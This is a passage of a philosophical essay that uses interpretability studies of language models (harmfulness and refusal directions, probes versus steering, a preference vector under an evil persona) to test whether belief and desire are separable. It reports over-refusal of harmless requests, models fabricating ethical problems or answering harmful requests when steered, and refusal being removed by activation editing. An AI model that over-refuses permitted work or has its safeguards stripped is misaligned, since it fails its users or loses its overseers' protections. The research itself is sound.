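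The causal inner product has other limits. Lee and colleagues object that it relies on pairs of tokens at the last layer, while most probes read middle layers. Its supporters reported that the vectors for unrelated concepts are at right angles under it, but later researchers pointed out that even random vectors are nearly at right angles in a space with so many dimensions. Kiho Park's newer paper adds that the earlier work looked at the difference between two tokens' scores, which can stay fixed while the tokens' probabilities change.

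Some evidence from before the last layer also fits the anti-Humean view. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B what day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions. They averaged the model's activations at layer 28 for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve to the probabilities the model assigned to the days. Both curves were loops with the days in order, and distances along one correlated at 0.99 with distances along the other. Moving the activation along its loop from Monday to Thursday made the model's answer pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days.

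The experiment does not reveal anything desire-like, because a belief about which day is correct would also affect the model's answer. A besire theorist could say that one structure both represents the days and controls the answer, but layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, so the activations there may only contain the answer the model is about to give.

### Truthfulness and sentiment in three models

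The most direct test of the gap comes from Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Earlier researchers had compared a trained probe with the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker also tested directions between the two, using the formula

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. A small λ keeps most of the covariance correction, and a large λ makes the direction almost the same as the mean difference. In the formality example, the direction is (1 + λ, −8). It starts at the best probe when λ is close to zero, is 45 degrees from the mean difference when λ is 7, and approaches the mean difference as λ grows. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance of an entry within a class.

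They tested 14 directions in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, at a layer slightly before the middle of each model. For truthfulness, the probe had to separate true from false answers to questions, and steering was meant to make the true answer more likely relative to the best false one. For sentiment, the probe had to separate positive from negative Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, and steering was meant to make positive words more likely after "Overall, the experience was". They compared all directions at the same side effect on 200 unrelated sentences, so no direction could score better just by disrupting the model more.

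In all six combinations of model and feature, the best probe was at or near λ = τ, and the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference. The best probes gave a text with the feature a higher score than a text without it 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the mean difference.

Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model, which gave 60 combinations of model, layer and feature. In 59 of them, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer the model at all.

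The size of the gap depended on the feature. At the main layer, steering with the best truthfulness probe had 21 to 64 percent of the effect of steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the range was 99 to 111 percent. Neither result requires a second state, because the network in the formality example produced figures of 63 and 99 percent with a single variable for the request. A Humean therefore can't conclude from these figures alone that truthfulness involves two states and sentiment only one.

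A control experiment gives another reason not to count states this way. In the original tests, the sentiment probe used up to 120 words of a review, whereas the steering prompt used only the first 24 words and the phrase about the experience. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the tests with matching texts for probing and steering. The table gives the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

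| Feature | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% |

Directions closer to the mean difference still steered better in all six combinations, but the size of the gap changed greatly. The results for sentiment now looked much more like those for truthfulness. In Gemma, the truthfulness direction became better than the mean difference, mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect by about two thirds. If the size of the gap showed how many states a model had, rewording the test would change that number.

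Gemma also provides the case that looks most like a pure desire. Its mean difference had success rates of only 60 percent for truthfulness and 63 percent for sentiment, yet steering along it changed the model's behaviour. But a direction can be connected to a feature and still be a bad probe for it, because of unrelated variation along that direction. In the formality example, the mean difference was right only 57 percent of the time and was still the best steering direction.

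Sadeghi and Becker also predicted how well each direction would steer, assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects behaviour. For this they needed only each direction's angle to the mean difference, how hard they could push along that direction before reaching the limit on side effects, and how well the mean difference itself steered. The predictions correctly located the best steering directions in all six combinations and correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. This suggests that the probe steered badly mainly because so little of the push went along the mean difference.

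It also suggests that the later layers do not use the feature the way the best probe does. The probe can cancel out irrelevant variation with a precision that the model may never use. So the gap may be between how a researcher can best read the feature and how the model uses it, rather than between the model's belief and its desire.

For sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, some intermediate directions steered better than predicted, so the part of the push at right angles to the mean difference also had an effect. A Humean might look for a separate motivating component in that part. However, Sadeghi and Becker found that when they matched the texts, the advantage of intermediate directions over the mean difference disappeared in LLaMA and shrank from 56 to 31 percent in Qwen.

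### Carrying directions from one model to another

A different comparison seems more favourable to the Humean. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the activations of each pair of models, then used the maps to transfer directions from one model to the other. The map from the first model to the second transfers a displacement. Transferring a probe requires the reverse map, because the probe scores an activation in the second model using the corresponding activation in the first.

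The carried probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes. The carried mean differences kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect of the second model's own mean differences, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The Humean might say that the models share a way of registering truth or sentiment but not a way of acting on it, so registering and acting must be separate.

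The gap is not strong enough evidence for two states. Probe accuracy and steering strength are different quantities, and a near-perfect probe can lose much of its separation between the classes before its accuracy falls much. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes did better in 9 of the 12 comparisons instead of 11. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which could account for part of the loss in steering. By the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, 9 comparisons were inconclusive.

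Gemma's mean difference had almost no steering effect in LLaMA and Qwen when it was carried over as a scoring rule. When it was carried over as a displacement, it had 62 to 81 percent of the effect of those models' own mean differences. The same vector can therefore give very different results depending on how it is carried over, even if there is only one state in the model it came from.

### What would reveal a second variable

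A gap would favour the Humean only if it were more likely with two states than with one. The worked examples give no reason to think so, since one variable can produce a gap of 83 degrees and two variables can produce none. A gap does show that experimenters should check how well a probe steers before reusing it for steering, which is Sadeghi and Becker's practical conclusion.

To find a second variable, an experimenter has to measure more than one behaviour for the same feature, such as reporting the request and complying with it. If z alone carries the request for capitals, two pushes that change z by the same amount should not differ in their effect on either behaviour. If their effects do differ, z cannot be the whole explanation.

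The experimenter would still have to check that a push was not working through something unrelated. For instance, if the model avoids capitals in formal writing, a push that makes the prompt seem more formal could reduce compliance without affecting the report. The experimenter would then have separated the two behaviours without finding a desire for capitals. Sadeghi and Becker measured only one behaviour for truthfulness and one for sentiment, so their experiments cannot distinguish a model with one variable from a model with two variables that usually match.

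## Can what the model recognises be changed apart from what it does?

When a chat model refuses to explain how to steal a car, it seems to recognise that the request is harmful and then decline it. If the recognition is a belief and the declining comes from a separate desire, an experimenter should be able to change either one without changing the other. Refusal is a better test of this than truthfulness or sentiment, because researchers have measured both whether a model refuses a request and whether it says the request could cause harm.

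### Crossed cases

A chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word to mark where the answer should begin. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the template. At both positions, the model has already processed the whole request. They studied versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

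Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so the informative requests are the crossed cases, in which the model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. When it refuses a harmless request, it is often because the request contains an alarming word. For example, Llama 3 refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", although a strangle is an ordinary way of trading options.

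Zhao and colleagues averaged a model's activations for harmful requests that it refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for harmful requests that it accepted and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the request, these activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

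A model that accepts a request it has registered as harmful is rather like Ruth when she knows she must keep her promise and stays in bed. When Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness reading to classify requests one at a time, they identified 94 percent of the accepted harmful requests in Llama 2, but only 59 percent in Llama 3 and 55 percent in Qwen2. For many of the others, a simpler explanation may be that the model failed to recognise the harm, which would be a mistake of belief, as if Ruth had forgotten her promise.

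Other researchers have found similar cases. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) concludes that when safety fails in languages with little training data, the model has registered the harm but not acted on it. For each language, it reads a harmfulness direction to test whether the model registers harm, and pushes the model's activations along that direction to test whether it affects refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that harmless prompts that a model refused overlapped with prompts that it didn't refuse. This matches what Zhao and colleagues saw at the end of the request, but not at the end of the template.

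### Two directions that both produce refusals

Zhao and colleagues next computed two directions as mean differences. The harmfulness direction is the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request, and the refusal direction is the mean difference between refused and accepted requests at the end of the template.

They compared the directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In Llama 2 the cosine was about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. This alone is not evidence of two states, since a network with one variable can have two directions nearly as far apart.

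The cosine also depends on where researchers measure the two directions. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. The cosine was 0.16 when the refusal direction came from a later stage than the harmfulness direction, and 0.977 when both came from the end of the request. Reblitz-Richardson warns that the higher figure is close to circular, because both directions were computed from largely the same requests. *HARC* (2026) reports that the cosine varies by layer in Llama 3.1 8B, with the two directions diverging most in the late layers, and that five model families show the same structure.

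There may be no single refusal direction to measure. According to *Minionese* (2026), Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found infinite families of directions that can all control refusal, and concluded that linear effects alone are not enough to identify distinct mechanisms.

Steering is more informative than the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions. On Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94 percent of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100 percent. The harmfulness direction worked much less well on Llama 2 and Qwen2.

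A Humean can easily explain the Llama 3 result. On this view, pushing the model along the harmfulness direction gives it a false belief that the request is harmful, and it refuses because it also has a standing desire not to help with harm. Pushing it along the refusal direction supplies the motivation without the belief. But a besire theorist can say that pushing along the harmfulness direction strengthens a besire, which motivates the refusal without a separate desire. Since both pushes lead to refusals, we can't use the experiment to choose between these explanations.

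### The reply inversion task

To separate the two directions, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which a model must respond to harm with a word it would normally use to accept a request. After each request, they added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could and "No" otherwise. They steered the model and recorded whether its answer changed. The table gives the typical results for Qwen2. Llama 3 behaved similarly with a slightly different question.

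| Request | Correct answer | Push | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Towards harmfulness | Changes to Certainly |
| Harmless | No | Towards refusal | Stays No |
| Harmless | No | Away from refusal | Changes to Certainly |
| Harmful | Certainly | Away from harmfulness | Changes to No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Away from refusal | Stays Certainly |

The harmfulness direction therefore makes a model refuse an ordinary request but answer "Certainly" in this task. A tendency to produce particular words can't explain both effects. Both would make sense if the model treats the request as harmful and then does whatever the prompt calls for in that case. On Smith's account, a belief similarly leads to different actions when combined with different goals. The refusal direction pushes the model towards words of refusal in both situations, as we would expect of a motivating component.

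Zhao and colleagues also compared directions for different kinds of harm, and their results suggest another parallel with belief and desire. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories. For the refusal directions, the average was 0.89. When the researchers pushed requests involving hate, harassment and violence away from harmfulness, using that category's own direction changed the model's judgment on every request, while using the direction for political campaigning changed it on only 32 percent. A Humean would expect something like this, because Ruth has a different belief about each of her promises but one desire to keep them all.

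These experiments are the strongest evidence so far for the factoring reply in a language model, but later tests only partly support them. Reblitz-Richardson steered two other models along a harmfulness direction in the same kind of task. Steering changed 33 percent of the answers in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it changed 23 percent at first, but none in a stricter test that compared the harmfulness direction with random directions of the same size.

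The original comparison was also uneven, because Zhao and colleagues added the two directions in different places. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token of the prompt, including the template. When they added the refusal direction to the request alone, it had almost no effect. The refusal direction appears to matter mainly near the point where the model begins its answer.

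### A desire, or a tendency to say "No"

The Humean needs the refusal direction to carry a desire, but it might only make words such as "No" and "Sorry" more likely. It would then be an output tendency, like that of someone who says "fine" whenever a colleague asks how they are. We don't explain that tendency by a desire to be fine.

The table supports this suspicion. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm mostly intact, because the model still answers "No" for a harmless request when pushed towards refusal, and "Certainly" for a harmful one when pushed away from it. But a tendency to say "No" when pushed towards refusal and "Certainly" when pushed away would produce the same answers, whether or not the judgment was intact. For a harmless request, the correct answer is still "No" when the model is pushed away from refusal, but the model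 tends to answer "Certainly". If its judgment had survived and controlled the answer, it should have kept answering "No".

An experimenter could change the task so that the model answers "A" if a request could cause harm and "B" if it couldn't, with the letters swapped in half of the trials. If the model still answered correctly when pushed along the refusal direction, and refused the same requests when nobody asked about harm, it would have the motivation without the belief. If its answers became random, the push would have damaged its judgment too.

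An output tendency also differs from a desire in how it depends on the situation. Suppose the model wanted to avoid helping with a request. In an ordinary conversation, answering "No" would achieve that. In the reply inversion task, "No" only means that the request is harmless, so giving that answer would not help the model avoid helping. A desire should therefore affect the answer only if the model believes the answer will affect whether it gets what it wants. The push favours "No" in both situations, which made it look like a motivating component but also makes it look very unlike Ruth's motivation, since she calls a taxi when her car won't start.

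How researchers count refusals adds to the doubt. Zhao and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list of common refusals, such as "Sorry, I cannot". A model that wanted not to help could also give a vague answer, change the subject or offer something safer, and the count might miss all of these. Pursuing the same goal by different means is a mark of desire, and the experiments didn't test for it.

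*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports directions for eleven categories of refusal, extracted from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering along any of them produced refusals about equally well, and the directions differed mainly in how they made the models word the refusal. This partly supports the objection, because it shows that a refusal direction can carry a good deal of information about wording. But the models kept refusing when the wording changed, so refusal is not tied to one set of phrases. A Humean could call the different wordings means to the same end, although they are a narrow range of means.

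*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) suggests a way to separate wording from motivation. It used directions derived from task instructions to change how models took risks, then removed the component of each direction that reflected the wording. The effect on behaviour fell to about an eighth of its original size and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the effect on the models' self-reports kept about 60 percent of its size. Directions derived from the models' own choices kept about 70 percent of their effect on behaviour.

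An experimenter could also remove the part of the refusal direction that directly makes refusing words more likely. If the rest still led the model to avoid helping in whatever ways it could, the Humean would have a much better candidate for a desire. If the effect disappeared, the direction would have worked mostly by making those words more likely.

### Weakening refusal and testing judgment

The Humean also needs a case like Ruth's depression, where the belief survives without the motivation. Zhao and colleagues found that their harmfulness reading hardly changed in models they had altered to accept harmful requests. But an unchanged reading doesn't show that the model can still use the information.

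Reblitz-Richardson tested behaviour as well. After weakening refusal in three models, Reblitz-Richardson asked each model 48 multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Correct judgments before | Correct judgments after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo-3 7B | 58% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 0% | 88% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 48% | 75% | 60% |

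The shifts in judgment for OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 were within the range that random changes of the same size produced. These models resemble the listless Ruth. Llama 3.1 is closer to a besire theorist's prediction, because its judgment got worse as its refusals became rarer. Random changes left its accuracy at about 75 percent, so general damage doesn't explain its worse judgment.

Llama answered seven fewer questions correctly, and those questions were about moral scenarios in general, not the requests the models had stopped refusing. A model could judge the scenarios correctly and still fail to recognise that a particular request was harmful. An anti-Humean can also compare the experiment to disconnecting a thermostat's wire, which stops the heating without dividing the strip.

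Knowing whether judgment and refusal use different information would help answer the anti-Humean. For pairs of matched requests, Reblitz-Richardson copied the parts of the activation that lay along up to sixteen directions that distinguish moral from neutral text from one request to the other. In OLMo-3, this transferred 66 percent of the full effect on a reading of the model's moral judgment, but only 24 percent of the full effect on a reading of its refusal.

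In Llama 3.1, a similar test at an earlier layer gave 79 percent for judgment and 85 percent for refusal. Judgment and refusal seem to use partly different information in OLMo-3 and largely the same information in Llama 3.1, which may be why weakening refusal harmed judgment only in Llama. But the OLMo-3 result for refusal comes from 42 pairs, and a direct estimate of the difference between judgment and refusal was too uncertain to rule out zero.

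The Humean needs only one clean separation, so the OLMo-3 result still counts despite the Llama 3.1 result. But the Llama 3.1 result does show that we can't assume every model has the same division. And the OLMo-3 experiment separated judgment only from a tendency to refuse, which might or might not be a desire.

### A desire in the weights

A Humean can concede that the refusal direction is not a desire and look for the desire elsewhere. Ruth's desire to keep her promises doesn't begin when she makes one, and she still has it while she is asleep. A network's weights may be the closest thing it has to such a standing desire, because they stay the same from one prompt to the next while its activations change.

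On this proposal, the belief that a request is harmful is an activation at the end of the request. The desire not to help with harm lies in the weights that link this activation to refusal. Together, the belief and the desire produce the refusal activation at the end of the template, so that activation is more like Ruth's intention to decline an invitation than her reason for declining it. This is an inference from the experiments, and Zhao and colleagues don't propose it.

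A small example shows how it would work. Let h be how strongly the model registers harm, and let k be the strength of the link to refusal. The refusal activation is then

refusal = k × h.

If h = 3 and k = 2, the refusal activation is 6. If an engineer sets k to 0, the model registers harm as strongly as before but no longer refuses. If k stays at 2 but the request is harmless (h = 0), the model keeps its tendency to refuse harmful requests but has nothing to refuse. The recognition of harm and the tendency to refuse could therefore each occur without the other, as separability requires.

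The way developers train models gives this proposal some support. They first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and later train it to behave as an assistant. Reblitz-Richardson compared copies of OLMo-3 from different stages. The directions that distinguish moral from neutral text had settled by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. By contrast, the final refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest equivalent in the pretrained model. Later training seems to have given the model a new way to act on information it could already represent.

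The number k is not part of any activation. A refusal activation of 6 could come from 2 × 3 or 3 × 2, and no way of splitting it would show which. If the desire lies in the weights, then no activation vector contains a belief and a desire as its components. The Humean can still claim that there are two states, but can't use vector splitting as evidence for it.

Treating the weights as a desire also risks finding desires everywhere, because weights give every activation its effects, including the effects that make a belief a belief. A thermostat's wire links the bent strip to the heating, and nobody thinks the wire wants the room to be warm. A besire theorist can compare the model to Millikan's chick, which is wired to run when it hears the hen's call, and say that the weights make the model's recognition of harm motivating without being a second state.

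To resist this, the Humean has to show that the weights do more than connect one kind of recognition to one kind of response. Suppose the same weights led the model to refuse when refusing would prevent harm, warn when a warning would be enough, and help when helping was safer. They would then combine with different beliefs to produce different actions, as a desire does.

One experiment on GPT-OSS is a small step towards this. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that an innocent-looking request would help someone do harm, the model refused all seven harmless requests in the test. Its weights hadn't changed, so the new information in the prompt made the difference. But the response was a refusal each time, which wiring like the chick's could also produce.

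The relevant weights would be hard to find in any case. In OLMo-3, the most important attention head accounted for about 12 percent of the specific contribution that attention heads made to refusal. The top ten accounted for 45 percent, and it took 67 heads to reach 80 percent. Other components of the network, called multilayer perceptrons, contributed 38 percent of the refusal activation. This doesn't refute the proposal, since Ruth's desires presumably also depend on many neurons. But it means that an experimenter can't change just one component, and changing so many might affect the belief too.

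### The capital of Norlandia

Refusal can also be the right response to a question with no answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and about matching real ones. From the fifth layer onwards, a linear probe separated 50 invented things from 50 real ones perfectly. Yet in a set with 100 invented things, Gemma made up an answer about 70 percent of the time.

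The researchers then tried to make Gemma act on this information. They built one detection direction from the mean difference between activations for invented and real things. The direction separated the two almost perfectly, but steering along it made Gemma refuse less often rather than more.

They built another detection direction from the fixed vectors the model uses to score tokens. They averaged the vectors for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted the average for confident ones, such as "Paris". Steering along this direction reduced made-up answers from about 70 to 40 percent, and Gemma didn't refuse any of the 50 real questions. The direction's cosine similarity with a refusal direction built the same way was 0.12.

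Gemma is a less clear case of a listless agent than Ruth. It appears to register that something is wrong with the question and answers anyway, but the evidence that it recognises Norlandia as an invention comes from the researchers' detectors, whereas Ruth can tell us that she ought to get up. The signal was also graded, and it separated obscure real things from well-known ones almost perfectly, so Gemma may register only that a name is unfamiliar. Someone who has never heard of Nauru can believe that it has a capital and try to guess the capital's name while still wanting to be honest.

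Galeone and colleagues also give a more mechanical explanation. Near the end of the network, the activation for a question about Norlandia mainly promotes copying the start of the name, "Nor", into the answer. Removing the part of the activation along the detection direction barely changed this prediction. The same copying happens with real things, so it isn't a failure of motivation specific to invented ones. Ruth would be in a similar position if she recognised that she should turn left today but turned right from habit.

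The small cosine between detection and refusal doesn't strengthen the Humean's case. The two detection directions both separate invented from real things, yet they are also nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.11. If a near right angle were a reason to count detection and refusal as a belief and a desire, it would also be a reason to count the two detection directions as two beliefs about the same thing.

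Galeone and colleagues found a similar gap in a case where nobody would attribute a belief and a desire to the model. They asked Gemma for answers in JSON, a standard format for data, and compared answers that began directly with a curly bracket with answers that put the data inside a code block. One direction, built from the vectors for the two opening tokens, could both identify the format and change it on every question. A second direction, built from the mean difference between activations for the two formats, was nearly at right angles to the first, even though the model was only choosing how to begin its answer.

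The hand-picked words may explain why the cosine of 0.12 was above zero. The detection direction uses five cautious words ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This") and five confident ones ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1"). The refusal direction uses four refusing words ("No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I") and four complying ones ("The", "Yes", "is" and "It"). Both directions have "I" on the positive side and "The" on the negative side, which raises the cosine, but they have "It" on opposite sides, which lowers it.

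We can estimate how much this matters by supposing that the vectors for different words all have length 1 and are at right angles. Each shared word then adds or subtracts 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20, so the dot product of the two directions is 1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20 = 1/20. Their squared lengths are 10/25 = 0.4 and 8/16 = 0.5, which gives

cosine = 0.05 / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11.

This is only a rough guide, because real word vectors are not so tidy. It is inferred from the published word lists, and Galeone and colleagues do not report it as a finding. Still, the shared words alone could produce nearly all of the reported cosine.

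Galeone and colleagues found cosines from 0.12 to 0.20 in four models and took the consistency as evidence that their choice of words wasn't responsible. But they used the same lists for every model, so the overlap could have raised the cosine in all of them. In Gemma, the cosine was almost identical before and after the model's training as an assistant, at 0.1197 and 0.1200, while the detection reading reversed. Real things scored higher than invented ones before the training and lower afterwards. The cosine therefore measures the relation between two sets of words and gives very little evidence about whether the model recognises an invention.

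Galeone and colleagues also claim a "double dissociation" between detecting and acting. Gemma detects invented things but usually doesn't refuse questions about them. Llama 3.2 1B refused every such question, even though its detection and refusal directions had a cosine of only 0.20, so they argue that its refusals don't come from detection. But Llama did answer questions about real things, and Galeone and colleagues accept that some signal about the difference must affect whether it refuses, so this isn't a case of acting without recognising. The comparison is also between two models, and a separation between detecting and acting in one doesn't show that they are separate in the other.

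Most of these experiments used 20 to 55 questions per condition. The researchers had some success turning the hand-picked detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On new questions about invented things, refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent when the names were obviously made up and from 13 to 60 percent when they sounded plausible. The model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things. However, the researchers had chosen the angle using only 20 invented and 20 real things, and in that test every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave 80 to 90 percent refusals. The results therefore do not show that mixing detection with refusal works better than either alone.

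Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found a similar failure with trivia questions. In seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, they trained probes to predict when an answer would be wrong, then steered along the directions they found. Steering never turned a wrong answer into a right one. Their probes were much weaker than those for invented things. They rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a right one only 58 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

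Roy and colleagues say they can't tell whether the directions merely accompany mistakes or whether their steering method was wrong. Their result is also hard to use as a case of belief without desire, because steering can't supply a fact that the model never learned. A model that recognised its ignorance and wanted to be accurate would still have failed the test, since "I don't know" didn't count as a success.

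In a fairer test, the experimenter would ask Gemma whether each named place exists and what its capital is. If Gemma answered that Norlandia doesn't exist and then named its capital, its case would be much closer to that of Ruth in bed. The experimenter could then look for a push that changed the second answer without changing the first.

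## Can a direction that encodes preference or value be split into belief and desire?

A refusal direction may only make certain words more likely, which makes it a weak candidate for a besire. A direction that represents how good something is would be a stronger candidate. When Ruth sees a job as worth doing, she seems to judge that it is worthwhile and to be drawn to it at the same time, and a besire theorist will say that the judgment and the attraction are a single state. Researchers have found several directions in language models that track something like goodness and also affect what the models do.

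### A probe trained on choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for an evaluative representation in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. They gave it pairs of tasks to choose between, drawn from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, requests from real ChatGPT users and harmful requests.

From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, using a Thurstonian model. In such a model, the appeal of a task varies a little from one choice to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ. The probability of choosing task i over task j is

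P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to a point. If the spreads are 0.6 and 0.8 and the averages differ by 1, the model should choose the better-liked task about 84 percent of the time. The fitted utilities are the values of μ that make the observed choices most probable.

Gilg and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from Gemma's activation at the end of the request. They call the probe's weights the preference vector. On tasks outside the training set, the predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87, and at 0.83 when the training set included no tasks on the same topic. For a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.87.

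A Humean can accept all of this and say that a decodable desire is still only a desire. If a brain scan revealed that Ruth wanted toast, her desire for toast would not become a belief. Whether a state has a belief's direction of fit depends on what the state responds to, not on whether an experimenter can read it. The correlations also fit an anti-Humean reading, on which the vector represents a task as good and this representation moves the choice without help from a separate desire, much as thirst does on Swartzer's hypothesis.

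### The same task under a different persona

A probe could predict choices just from what a task is about. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on a text encoder, a model that turns text into vectors and makes no choices. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the first. The researchers also kept the tasks the same and changed Gemma's preferences by telling it that it was Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake.

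The test compared 500 harmful requests with harmless requests on the same topics, each followed by a compliant response. On the preference vector, the harmful versions scored 4.52 lower by default but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. With the encoder, they scored 3.23 lower by default and still 1.01 lower under the persona, although the encoder received the same text, including the description of Kross.

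The reversal is good evidence that the vector is evaluative, but Gilg and colleagues found it only in Gemma and only after a completed response. At the end of the request in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the difference moved towards zero without changing sign. Smaller changes of preference gave more consistent results. When a prompt said that the model adored or hated cheese, the change in a relevant task's score correlated with the change in the model's choices at about 0.95 in both models. The correlation was 0.88 when two preferences conflicted, for instance when the prompt said that the model loved cheese but found maths tedious, and the task was a maths problem about cheese.

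Humeans can use these results because the maths problem did not change. A belief about the problem should therefore have stayed the same, whereas a desire to work on it could easily change. An anti-Humean can answer, following McDowell, that people of different character see different reasons in the same situation. On this view, Kross sees the cruelty of a task as attractive, and seeing it that way draws him to it.

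A third possibility is that the vector is a belief about what the character wants. An actor playing Hamlet knows that Hamlet wants revenge and acts accordingly, but wants only to play the part well. Gemma might likewise represent which task Kross would prefer and choose it because of a standing tendency to stay in character. Gemma would then have a belief and a desire, but the desire would be to stay in character, not to do the task.

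### True statements score higher

The preference vector also distinguishes true statements from false ones, although it was trained only on choices between tasks. In one version of the test, which asked the model to say a given statement, true statements scored on average about 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones in Gemma and about 1.3 higher in Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random true statement outscores a random false one about 91 percent of the time in Gemma and 82 percent in Qwen.

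The vector seems to register whether a statement is a good one for the current character to make, which for the default assistant usually means a true one. When a prompt told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, the difference went from +1.9 to −1.84. A besire theorist might see support in the original difference, because beliefs respond to the truth, but Ruth doesn't stop believing that Paris is in France when she decides to lie about it. The evidence for this reading of the vector is weaker than the evidence from the harmful tasks, since the encoder's scores for true and false statements also reversed under an instruction to lie.

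Gilg and colleagues cite a similar finding by Yi-Long Lu and others, who report a single "Valence-Assent Axis" in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Steering along it changed the model's answers about value, sentiment and truth. So approving of something and agreeing that it is true may share a direction. That would fit a besire theorist's view, but a general tendency to answer "yes" could produce the same pattern.

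### From evaluation to choice

To test whether the vector affects choice, Gilg and colleagues added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, using the layer 23 probe and steering at the same layer. The probability that Gemma chose a task was about 0.01 under the strongest push away from it and about 0.99 under the strongest push towards it. The strongest push was 6 percent of the length of an average activation, and random vectors of the same length had no effect. Gilg and colleagues chose this range of strengths after looking at the results, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on the exact range.

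The same push worked on six other personas, raising the average probability from about 0.05 to 0.95. The same belief leads to different actions when combined with different desires, so if the vector meant "this task is harmless", pushing a task along it should have attracted the assistant and put Kross off. Instead, the push attracted both. This rules out a belief about harmlessness, but the vector could still encode a belief about what the current character would like, since the actor would also perform differently if given a false belief about Hamlet's wishes.

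Another experiment is more favourable to the anti-Humean. In one scenario, a finance chief asks for help with an email that tips off a friend about a secret takeover. Gemma normally pointed out the problem, but did so less often when the researchers pushed the relevant passage towards goodness. In versions with nothing wrong in them, Gemma invented an ethical problem 49 percent of the time when the researchers pushed the matching passage away from goodness, compared with 2 percent when they pushed a neutral passage elsewhere in the prompt.

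Here the vector changed what the model said was wrong with a text, and not just which task it chose. If Ruth merely disliked writing emails, she would put the job off, but she wouldn't accuse anyone of insider trading. The Humean can still reply that the vector might make the model believe something is wrong with the passage, and that a standing tendency to warn people would then lead it to report the problem. To show that the judgment and the motivation are one state, a besire theorist needs more than evidence that the vector changes both.

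To separate belief from desire, the Humean needs a push that changes one without the other. An experimenter could ask Gemma which of two tasks is more worthwhile and, separately, which it will do. If a push changed Gemma's choices but not its ratings of the tasks, Gemma would resemble the listless Ruth. In open-ended conversations, the preference vector moved the model's stated willingness from 0 to 12, past both ends of the intended 1-to-10 scale, but willingness is too close to desire to serve as the judgment of what is worthwhile.

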